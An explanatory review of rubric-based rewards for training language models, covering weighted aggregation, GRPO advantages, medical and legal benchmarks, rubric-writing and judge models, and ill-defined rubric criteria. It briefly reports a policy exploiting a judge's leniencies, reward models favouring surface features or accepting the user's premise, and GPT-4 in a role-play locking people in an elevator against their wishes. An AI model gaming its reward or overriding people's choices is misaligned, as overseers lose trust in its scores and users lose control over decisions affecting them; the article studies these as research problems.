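# Rubric-based reward models and the problem of ill-defined rubric areas

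## How a written rubric becomes a reward

Developers train large language models in stages. A model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt, called responses. A procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and an update makes responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers can shape the policy at this stage only through the reward, so the procedure that produces it matters a great deal.

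In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an ordinary program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to training on such checks, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because a fixed rule is hard for a policy to exploit, developers can train for a long time on a lot of data. But the method works only where a program can recognise a correct outcome.

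Medical advice has no such outcome. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has received a stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open, and asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule differs by region. Many different responses would serve this patient well. A good one might give an interval, or ask where the patient lives before giving one, and it should be readable and avoid false reassurance. No answer key covers all of these options and requirements. Creative writing is even harder to check against a key, because two good short stories may have no sentences in common.

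For open-ended tasks, developers have mostly relied on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Wolfe notes that this method needs many comparisons, and that developers lose control over which qualities count because a single preference label combines them all. Wolfe adds that the reward model can learn to score responses on surface features such as length or formatting.

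A rubric is a set of written criteria, usually weighted, for judging responses to a prompt. Another language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition. Yes-or-no criteria suit reinforcement learning because a program can add up the answers, though they don't record how well a response meets each one.

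The idea has two well-known forerunners, both in safety training. In Constitutional AI (2022), Bai and colleagues wrote a fixed list of general principles and had a model give feedback based on them. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into short propositions, for instance that a response criticises the user's request in judgmental language. A grader model answered yes or no to each proposition, and the probability of a "yes" fed into the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places the fixed principles of Constitutional AI at one end of a scale, and rubrics that a person or model writes afresh for each prompt further along it.

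### From criteria to a single number

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt-specific version that most later work starts from. Each training prompt has its own rubric. One medical prompt describes a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. Two criteria labeled "essential" require the response to apply the formula of base deficit times body weight times 0.3 and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the four hours. Under three "important" criteria, the response should show the steps of the calculation, use the patient's data correctly, and explain why only part of the deficit is corrected at first. One "optional" criterion covers the meaning of the base deficit. The last is a "pitfall",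 the label for common mistakes.

The policy then writes several responses to the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 per prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling to make them differ. For each response the judge receives a criterion and returns a verdict, 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. What remains is aggregation, the step that turns the verdicts into one reward. The explicit way of doing this is a weighted average:

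reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of a criterion and v is the verdict on it. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. With these weights, the bicarbonate rubric totals 5.3, so a response that gives the right formula and dose but meets none of the other five criteria earns 2.0/5.3, or about 0.38.

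The automatic check is a special case of the formula. If the rubric has a single criterion of weight 1, and a program replaces the judge by comparing the answer with the known one, the reward is the ordinary verifiable reward of 0 or 1. Rubrics extend the formula to tasks where correctness has many parts that only a reader can assess.

Gunjal and colleagues explain that they phrase pitfall criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting one raises the score. Yet the pitfall in their bicarbonate rubric opens with "Does not mention the risks" and has a weight of −1, and they instruct the model that writes the medical rubrics to open pitfalls this way. Unless someone rewrote the criterion before training, the pitfall label's positive weight of 0.9 would reward a response for leaving out the risks, at least if the judge took the wording literally.

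Implicit aggregation does not use the formula. The judge receives the prompt, the response and the whole rubric with its labels, and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights. But the rating combines two decisions, which criteria the response meets and how much each one matters, so a developer who finds a strange reward cannot trace it to a criterion. With the formula, the developer can check the 0 or 1 recorded for each criterion, which also makes it easier to find the unclear parts of a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from implicit aggregation and call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle, but they leave the choice to practitioners.

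### From the number to an update

A reward of 0.6 means little in isolation. On an easy prompt it may be the policy's worst effort and on a hard one its best, so the update needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets the baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. Shao and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. The result for each response is its advantage:

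advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When the reward covers the response as a whole, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the same advantage. If a response has a positive advantage because of one sentence and its other five are padding, the update reinforces all six. To limit each update, GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that a single batch cannot change that probability much, and uses a penalty to keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself.

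To see the arithmetic in the stent case, take criterion A, "asks for the patient's location", which follows Fan and Yoon's example. Suppose it has weight 3, and add criterion B, "gives a check-up interval", with weight 2. The policy writes four responses, and the judge's verdicts are all correct.

| Response | A (weight 3) | B (weight 2) | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
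| 1. Asks where the patient lives, gives no interval | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 2. Gives an interval, does not ask | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 3. Gives an interval in other words, does not ask | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 4. Offers general reassurance only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 | −1.61 |

The mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.218. Training will make the first response much more likely, the second and third slightly more likely, and the fourth much less likely. The first response still doesn't give the patient an interval. It ranks highest because the other three scored lower, and the size of its lead reflects the larger weight given to criterion A.

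A response's advantage therefore depends on the other responses to the same prompt. If the third response had instead both asked for the location and given an interval, the rewards would be 0.6, 0.4, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The advantage of the second response would fall from 0.23 to −0.28, even though its text was the same. If all four responses earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the rubric on that prompt. A criterion is useful for training only to the extent that it separates the responses the policy actually writes.

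Dividing by the standard deviation also stretches small differences. In a group with rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the last response trails the others by only 0.2, but its advantage is −1.73, lower than that of the stent response that met no criterion. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts on which the responses vary little. A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids this by leaving out the division, but that gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few responses succeed, and those may be the most instructive. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the formula for the standard deviation also matters slightly. The table uses the population form, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by four. The sample form divides it by three and would give 0.99, 0.20, 0.20 and −1.39. In practice, programs also add a small constant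 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal.

GRPO is the most common algorithm in this field. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, eight use GRPO and one extends it, while three use PPO and one extends PPO. Newer variants of GRPO can do better on the same task. When Fan and Yoon trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, it scored 7.15% on a hard medical benchmark with GRPO, 8.18% with GSPO, 8.64% with DAPO and 9.72% with Dr. GRPO. They ran each configuration once, so the order among the variants may not be reliable.

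### The tests that measure the result

Researchers need some way to tell whether a policy trained on rubrics has improved, and three benchmarks recur in this literature.

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a layperson or a clinician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and its rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria. A model-based grader decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the response is scored on the points it earns relative to the maximum possible. A low score does not necessarily mean bad medical advice, since responses written by physicians scored only 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on the same benchmark, or 59.0 inside a workspace built for clinicians, as reported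 in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) does for law and finance roughly what HealthBench does for medicine. It has 1,100 tasks, which 182 professionals wrote based on their own work, and 19,356 criteria. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, with whole-number weights from −10 to 10. A negative weight marks a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The best models of November 2025 scored 0.39 on the Hard subset for finance (the 300 hardest tasks) and 0.37 on the Hard subset for law (the 250 hardest).

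Akyürek and colleagues asked for criteria so objective that most readers would agree on the verdict, and a second group of experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Two experts grading the same responses agreed less closely on the verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The better of the judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

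Unlike a rubric-scored benchmark, GPQA Diamond has an answer key. The full GPQA set contains 448 questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled outsiders answered 34% correctly after an average of more than half an hour online. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the Diamond subset as the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. The best models now answer nearly all of them correctly, with GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, but the test still separates the small models that most rubric experiments train. It is mainly useful here as an outside check, because its scoring doesn't use a rubric.

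### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on some 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on a similar number of science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the judge. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, both using reference answers. The most informative comparison is with a policy trained on 1-to-10 ratings from a judge that saw only the prompt and the response. The judge gives the same kind of rating under implicit aggregation, so almost the only difference is whether it saw the rubric.

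The best rubric variant beat the bare rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, both relative gains. For an earlier version of the work, Scale AI, the company where it was done, reported HealthBench scores of 0.2489 for the bare rating and 0.3194 for the rubric, a relative gain of 28% but an absolute gain of about 0.07. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of four generic criteria, which included correct information and concise wording.

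The HealthBench result is weaker because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the final test. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge's leniencies would also score higher on the test. The GPQA gain is smaller but less open to this objection, since the score depends on picking the right option. Gunjal and colleagues averaged that score over ten runs.

They also trained policies under four different judges. The policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics, and between 22.0% and 25.4% with bare ratings. The policy trained under the smallest judge, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved most, from 22.0% to 26.7%. Gunjal and colleagues take the results as a sign that rubrics make training more consistent across judges. The evidence for that is weak, as the spread shrank only from 3.4 points to 2.9, and the rubric added just a tenth of a point with the 14-billion-parameter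 judge. A separate test gives stronger evidence that rubrics help small judges. It compared clinician-approved answers with deliberately worsened copies, using about 3,000 pairs. Every judge picked the better answer more often with a rubric than without, and the smaller judges improved most.

A further experiment, which trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, partly separates the effect of the rubric format from that of the reference answers behind the rubrics. Training on bare ratings, with neither a rubric nor a reference answer, led to a score of 23.9%. When the judge could compare each response with a reference answer, still without a rubric, the score rose to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing any reference answer gave nearly the same score, 32.0%, and rubrics written with the reference answer in view gave 35.9%. Rubrics or reference answers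 alone thus added about eight points, and the two together added twelve.

The details of rubric design mattered less than one might expect. Cutting the rubrics down to the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9% in a companion test, so breadth seems to help. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the labels that mark importance raised it slightly, to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to be useful, because writing good ones requires foreseeing how the policy will fail. The policy trained on HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%, about a point below the policy trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers.

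## Who writes the criteria, and models trained to apply them

Physician-written rubrics had no advantage in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, but other comparisons favour human-written rubrics. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares a policy trained with human-written rubrics to one trained with rubrics that o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. The policy trained with human-written rubrics scored higher on three of four measures, with a largest gap of 51.8 to 46.4, and 0.4 lower on the fourth.

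*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics directly, without training a policy. It collected 1,147 pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse response looks better, for instance by being longer or sounding more confident. A judge model then had to pick the better response in each pair. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it wrote itself and 84.9% with one written by a human. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the judge's own. This gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. More computing time didn't close it. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 of its own rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%.

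### What each source gets wrong

Experts mostly write relevant criteria, but the moderate agreement between PRBench's graders suggests that these criteria leave room for judgement. For RubricBench, two annotators drafted each rubric without seeing any responses, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts and removed subjective or ambiguous items. The finished rubrics still had gaps. For one question about hydration, both responses met every criterion, so the judge preferred the one that fitted better with "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric did not mention.

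A model that sees only the prompt often writes criteria that are easy to check but beside the point. In one RubricBench example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate, but the model's rubric checks the arithmetic and so favours a response that assumes 3% over one that asks. Zhang and colleagues rated 13.7% of model-written criteria as both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model rubrics written from health prompts alone lack the fine-grained clinical criteria that people include. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) finds that some model-written criteria are generic or combine several requirements, and that some favour the weaker response.

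A reference answer supplies the missing substance, but the criteria may then require one particular route to a good answer. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) contains an example, although there the model sketched the ideal answer itself. The task is to find the smallest sum of two positive integers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. Dividing both numbers by 8 leaves a coprime pair with product 14, either 1 and 14 or 2 and 7, so the answer is 16 + 56 = 72. The model's first criterion requires all valid pairs, "including (1,14), (2,7), (7,2), (14,1)". Taken literally, it fails a correct solution that lists each pair once.

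A model that sees two competing responses can aim its criteria at the differences between them, but it may write the comparison into a criterion. One rubric in Kawabata and Sugawara's *C2* asks whether the response gives 72 "or does it provide an incorrect value (e.g., 120)?" The other response's answer was 120, so a judge who must reply yes or no could say yes to both responses. The paper's trained rubric writer kept this question, and GPT-5 still gave its rubric four out of five. Another rubric in *C2*, for a programming task, both requires and forbids storing the results in a list.

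### Keeping the rubrics that reproduce a preference

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a large dataset of rubrics by contrasting a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. For the science and medical prompts, two existing reward models, not people, ranked the responses.

GPT-4.1-Mini wrote each rubric in three steps. It first listed the explicit requirements of the prompt, which became "hard rules". It then noted specific reasons why the preferred response was better, and finally restated each reason as a "principle" that would apply to any topic. Under the instructions, a criterion is invalid if it mentions a particular name, number or fact. This stops the rubric from just describing the winning response, but it also rules out the most useful kind of criterion in a medical rubric, such as one that specifies the formula and dose in the bicarbonate case.

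The hard rules can also be unclear. Any rule stated in the prompt counts as hard, so "use strong imagery and creative language" is a hard rule, just like a paragraph limit.

Liu and colleagues then filtered the rubrics. They gave a judge the prompt, the rubric and both responses, and kept the rubric only if the judge chose the preferred response. If a prompt had more than two ranked responses, the judge also had to be right on at least half of the possible pairs. The filter removes rubrics that mislead the judge, but it does not show that the remaining rubrics help. With a single pair, half of all rubrics would pass if the judge ignored them and guessed, and more would pass if the judge could already tell which response was better.

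The remaining rubrics trained two models, which together form Rubric-RM. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learns to judge a pair by that rubric. Both learn by imitation. For the writer, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the rubric | prompt, rubric so far)

and the judge's loss has the same form, with the judgement as the text to predict. Liu and colleagues tested the pair on eight benchmarks of preference prediction. The version built on two eight-billion-parameter Qwen models averaged 70.1%, against 61.7% for the best rival of similar size and 57.7% for the same Qwen model without the training. A majority vote over five judgements raised the average to 73.0%.

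The gains for policies were smaller. Liu and colleagues used Rubric-RM's choices to train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no numerical reward. A seven-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 using a rival reward model.

### Training the writer and the judge in turn

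Imitation teaches the writer what rubrics look like, but not whether its own rubrics lead the judge to the right choice. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, added that signal. Their system, Rubric-ARM, begins with imitation and then trains both models by reinforcement learning towards one objective:

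maximise the average of 1(o = o*)

Here o is the judge's choice, o* is the recorded preference, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The average runs over preference pairs, the rubrics the writer might produce, and the judgements the judge might then make.

Training alternates between the two models. First, the writer stays fixed and supplies one stored rubric per pair, and the judge trains on those rubrics with GRPO. The judge also receives a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. Then the judge stays fixed and the writer proposes several rubrics for each prompt. The writer receives a reward of 1 for each rubric with which the judge chooses correctly.

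If the writer and the judge were updated at the same time, each would be learning from a version of the other that was changing. Suppose the writer proposes "the response is concise", and the judge takes this to mean under 100 words and chooses correctly. The update makes the writer more likely to propose that criterion. But if the same update shifts the judge towards reading "concise" as "free of repetition", the writer has adapted to an interpretation the judge is no longer as likely to use, and the judge has adapted to rubrics the writer is becoming less likely to produce.

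Xu and colleagues support the schedule with an analysis of how noisy each model's updates are. For the writer, they show that

variance = average of p(1 − p)‖u‖² + variance of p·u across rubrics

where p is the probability that the judge is correct under a given rubric, and u is the direction of change that would make the writer produce that rubric more often. The first term comes from chance in the judge's decision, and the second from differences between rubrics. A judge training on a stored rubric faces only the first kind of noise.

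For example, suppose the writer chooses between two rubrics with equal probability, u is +1 for one and −1 for the other, and the judge is right 90% of the time under the first and 50% under the second. The first term is then 0.17 and the second is 0.49, so most of the noise comes from the choice of rubric, while the average update is only 0.2. But this derivation leaves out the baseline that GRPO subtracts. In this example, subtracting the average reward of 0.7 removes the second term and cuts the total variance from 0.66 to 0.17.

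The analysis also compares training the judge with training the writer, but it does not compare alternating between them with training both at once. Xu and colleagues report no experiment that trains both at once, either. The explanation is plausible, but they have shown only that the order matters, since training the writer first in each round lowered the average score from 74.8% to 72.4%.

Rubric-ARM's 74.8% compares with 70.1% for Rubric-RM on the same benchmarks, and voting raised Rubric-ARM's score to 76.2%. On a test of writing preferences that neither system had trained for, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% and Rubric-RM 60.3%. Changing the order of the responses moved Rubric-ARM's scores by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22 for one older judge.

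### Searching for the rubric behind a reward model

OpenAI researchers have used a similar search to find out what an existing reward model favours. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which looks for the rubric that minimises

average of KL( rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) )

For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, rm is the reward model's probability that y₁ is better, and llm is the judge's probability when it applies the rubric. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities match. If the reward model gives 80%, the penalty is 0.09 for a judge at 60%, 0.53 for one at 30% and 0.43 for one at 99%. ARGO therefore penalises a judge for assigning too high a probability to the favoured response, whereas Rubric-ARM rewards only the final choice.

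A model proposes rubrics, and a fixed judge applies each one to the training pairs. A reinforcement learning update then favours the rubrics that agree best with the pairs' preference labels, and the instructions for the next round are rewritten using the results. Each rubric covers a whole domain, such as chat, rather than a single prompt. Rubrics learned from a reward model based on typical ChatGPT users' preferences agreed with that model on about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics learned from the users' raw choices reached about 64% agreement, probably because the reward model smooths out noise in those choices.

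The rubrics revealed some undesirable preferences. One rubric describes concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and records a preference for accepting the user's premise. A reward model for web pages preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

The rubrics also changed form during the search. Early rubrics for a second group of raters, who knew OpenAI's policies well, had explicit caps, such as an overall score of at most 3 for a response with invented references. Later rubrics dropped most caps and weights and left the weighing to the judge, and agreement rose. Sodhi and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rubrics, and they say it is unclear whether editing a rubric would reliably change a policy's behaviour.

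### What these objectives select for

All three systems favour rubrics that lead a particular judge to prefer whichever of two responses the label marks as better. If the label reflects a preference for confident guesses, a rubric that rewards them scores well. None of the objectives requires every criterion to be clear, because one clear criterion can decide which response is preferred while the others contribute nothing.

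In an example from *OpenRubrics*, the prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, and the rubric has eight criteria. Only the paragraph limit can be checked by counting. The other seven criteria, such as original expressions and a consistent tone, are matters of degree. The judge, instructed to start with the most objective rule, correctly rejected the response that broke the limit. If the reward were instead an equally weighted average of the eight criteria, the paragraph limit would account for only an eighth of it.

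Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much a rubric affects a judge's choice and found that most rubrics a model wrote for itself barely changed the judge's probabilities. On 300 difficult pairs, rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised a Qwen judge's accuracy from 61.0% to 74.7%, and those it rated poorly lowered it to 49.3%. GPT-5 saw both responses when it rated the rubrics, so it may have rated a rubric highly partly because the rubric favored the correct response.

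Criteria selected for consistent verdicts can also be irrelevant to the task. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose among revised criteria by how far each one separated six sample responses and how closely different judges agreed on it. The chosen criteria scored best on both measures, but 17.84% of them did not fit the task. A criterion about the number of headings, for example, could separate responses perfectly and have every judge agree, and still be irrelevant. When Qian and colleagues first removed the criteria that did not fit, none remained among those chosen, and most of the gains were kept. Accuracy at predicting preferences was 49.0% before this change and 49.9% after, a difference within chance for 750 pairs.

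### Scoring pairs and scoring single responses

GRPO needs a reward for each response, so a rubric that works for comparing pairs may not be enough. For example, most judges would agree that a 60-word response meets the criterion "avoids unnecessary elaboration" better than a 600-word response with the same content. A 250-word response on its own is harder to judge, because the criterion sets no limit.

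Ordinary reward models also learn from pairs, usually by minimising −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻), where R⁺ and R⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and σ converts their difference into a probability. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) points out that this determines only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and GRPO would remove the 5 when it subtracts the group's average. An unclear criterion does more damage because the judge may be strict with one 250-word response and lenient with the next, and subtracting an average does not remove that inconsistency.

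Judges usually predict preferences better when they see both responses. In *MENLO* (2025), which tests how native a response sounds in 47 languages, seeing both raised accuracy by up to 18.0%, even with a detailed five-point rubric. In *CriterAlign* (2026), one criterion-based method predicted preferences between programs with at most 55.0% accuracy when the judge scored each program separately, and 61.8% when it compared them. A judge without criteria reached 60.4%, so the criteria helped only when the judge compared the programs.

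The legal-grading survey *SoK* (2026) describes an even larger difference. Attorneys recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely did so when they scored them with rubrics. The test favoured comparison because the better answers were better in every respect and nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers.

Comparison has its own weakness, because the judge must pick a winner even when the responses are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 on a ten-point scale. When it saw the responses in pairs, it still picked winners, and often changed its choice when asked again. A comparison also records less information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that verdicts on single responses imply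 a preference between them, but a preference does not show which criteria either response met.

Liu and colleagues list scoring single responses as an open problem for OpenRubrics. Xu and colleagues avoid it by comparing each of the policy's responses with a reference response from the same policy, presenting the pair in both orders. A response earns 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both. With this reward, a seven-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 46.8 to 55.4 on a set of instruction-following and preference tests, compared with 52.3 when a rival pairwise judge was used. But the reward has only three possible values, and if every response in a group beats the reference in both orders, all the advantages are zero.

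## What makes part of a rubric ill-defined

A judge that scores responses one at a time can rely only on the wording of the criterion, and one verb can change the verdict. Fan and Yoon contrast two versions of a criterion for the stent patient, "considers the patient's location" and "asks for the patient's location". If a response notes that guidelines differ between regions but neither asks where the patient lives nor gives an interval, it clearly fails the "asks" version. The wording of the "considers" version leaves it unclear whether the response passes. A lenient reader could say that the response takes location into account, while a strict reader could object that nothing in it depends on where this patient lives.

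The looser version is still clear for other responses:

| Response | "considers the patient's location" | "asks for the patient's location" |
|---|---|---|
| Asks where the patient lives | Met | Met |
| Lists the check-up schedule for each region, does not ask | Met | Not met |
| Notes that guidelines differ by region, nothing more | Unsettled | Not met |
| Offers general reassurance only | Not met | Not met |

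The definition therefore has to cover pairs of a criterion and a response, not criteria alone. A pair is settled if every reasonable reading of the rubric's text leads to the same verdict. An ill-defined area is a set of pairs for which reasonable readings lead to different verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), which compares written principles for AI with laws, gives a test for which readings are reasonable. A way of reading a rule passes if it relies on the text, has legal or practical support and is free of contradictions. Reading "considers the patient's location" as requiring a street address would fail this test.

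Clearer wording is not always better. If a criterion uses the word "asks", a response that lists schedules by region fails it, even though the list may serve the patient as well as a question would. He et al. describe the same trade-off in law, where precise rules adapt poorly to unforeseen cases and broad standards leave more to the interpreter. Legal systems can tolerate some broad standards because courts and agencies correct misreadings, but a training run usually has no such check.

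Data from HealthBench support a definition over pairs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on cases that each combined a prompt, a response and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed in 19% to 30% of cases in each of the benchmark's seven themes, so every theme contained both agreed and disputed cases. Disagreement was highest in the theme about seeking context, which would include a question about the patient's location.

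The criterion at issue explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, but wording can still matter. Suppose physicians disagreed in 10% of cases for half of the criteria and in 35% for the other half, which averages to the 22.5% observed overall. The criterion would then matter a great deal, but it would explain only 9% of the variation, because each case either produces a disagreement or does not.

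The definition also helps explain what Shan and Shao call semantic drift, in which a criterion's meaning changes during training while its text stays the same. They note that "factual accuracy" means something different for a policy that is mostly right than for one that is mostly wrong. In terms of pairs, the text and its ill-defined area can stay fixed while the policy starts to write responses that fall inside that area. Shan and Shao propose to measure drift by scoring a fixed set of responses at different points in training and checking how well the scores correlate. This would detect a change in the judge but miss a change in the policy's responses, because the fixed set contains none of the new ones.

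### How wording leaves a verdict open

Vague terms are the most familiar cause. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that awards ten points if "the summary is clear and sufficiently detailed", without specifying how much detail is sufficient. A rubric writer can clarify such terms with a checklist, a threshold, examples or a decision rule, such as counting an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. Some responses will still be borderline, but there will be fewer of them.

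Shan and Shao attribute ill-defined parts of a rubric to two properties of natural language, ambiguity and underspecification. The word "helpful" is ambiguous, for example, when its meaning depends on facts about the user that the rubric omits. A criterion is underspecified when it states what to assess but not how to judge it. "Considers the patient's location" is mainly underspecified, because the meaning of "location" is clear but what counts as considering it is not. They also suggest, as an open hypothesis, that underspecification can be useful because it leaves room to refine a rubric during training.

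Vague wording can be hard to spot because each word is ordinary. "Exactly 20 pages" looks precise, but the page count depends on the font size. *Chasing the Tail*, a 2025 paper on rubric-based rewards, lists "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as an example to avoid. A judge could pass or fail a response that names Toronto as the capital, and adding "is Ottawa" removes the doubt. Aich and colleagues also fault "Totals are correct" for a task with 30 invoices if the rubric does not list the totals, but that wording is clear and a correct verdict exists, so the pair is settled. A judge who cannot do the sums will still often get it wrong.

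A requirement that combines several qualities is ill-defined when the rubric doesn't specify how to score partial success. One of Aich and colleagues' examples gives ten points for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". Even if all graders agreed that a summary had the first four qualities but was dull, one could reasonably give it eight points and another none.

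Many criteria in HealthBench Professional specify how many of their parts a response must meet, using "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". If such a criterion has three parts and is worth six points, a response that meets one part earns six points under "at least one" and none under "all". It would earn two points if the parts were separate two-point criteria.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much this choice matters by splitting such criteria and grading the same responses again. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all" criteria raised them by about 19. The ranking of the six models did not change. Dixit and Hosseini regard bundled criteria as a flaw but acknowledge that a physician may have intended the bundle. The wording settles these verdicts, so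 the criteria are not ill-defined in the sense used here, even where a different scoring rule would be fairer.

Other criteria apply only under a condition that the rubric does not state. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a penalty for leaving out a disclaimer about medical uncertainty, which makes sense mainly when the response gives clinical advice. If a response only asks the stent patient where they live, a literal reader would apply the penalty, and another would call the criterion irrelevant. A judge limited to yes or no cannot record that a criterion does not apply.

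Lv and colleagues distinguish this from a prerequisite, such as when a response should get less credit for using evidence because its facts are wrong. The judge can correctly find both that the response uses evidence and that its facts are wrong. The error occurs during aggregation, when a weighted sum gives full credit for using evidence despite the wrong facts.

Finally, requirements can conflict. He et al. had GPT-4 play a robot operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. During a lockdown over a deadly virus, a couple insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in to keep them safe. Once told that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. Both confinement and release risk harm, and the law does not rank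 the two.

In a rubric, the conflict is more often between two criteria, such as being as helpful as possible and avoiding risk. Judges who see the whole rubric may disagree about whether one criterion is an exception to the other, which leaves the verdict open. If a judge sees one criterion at a time, both verdicts can be clear, and the weights determine which requirement takes priority.

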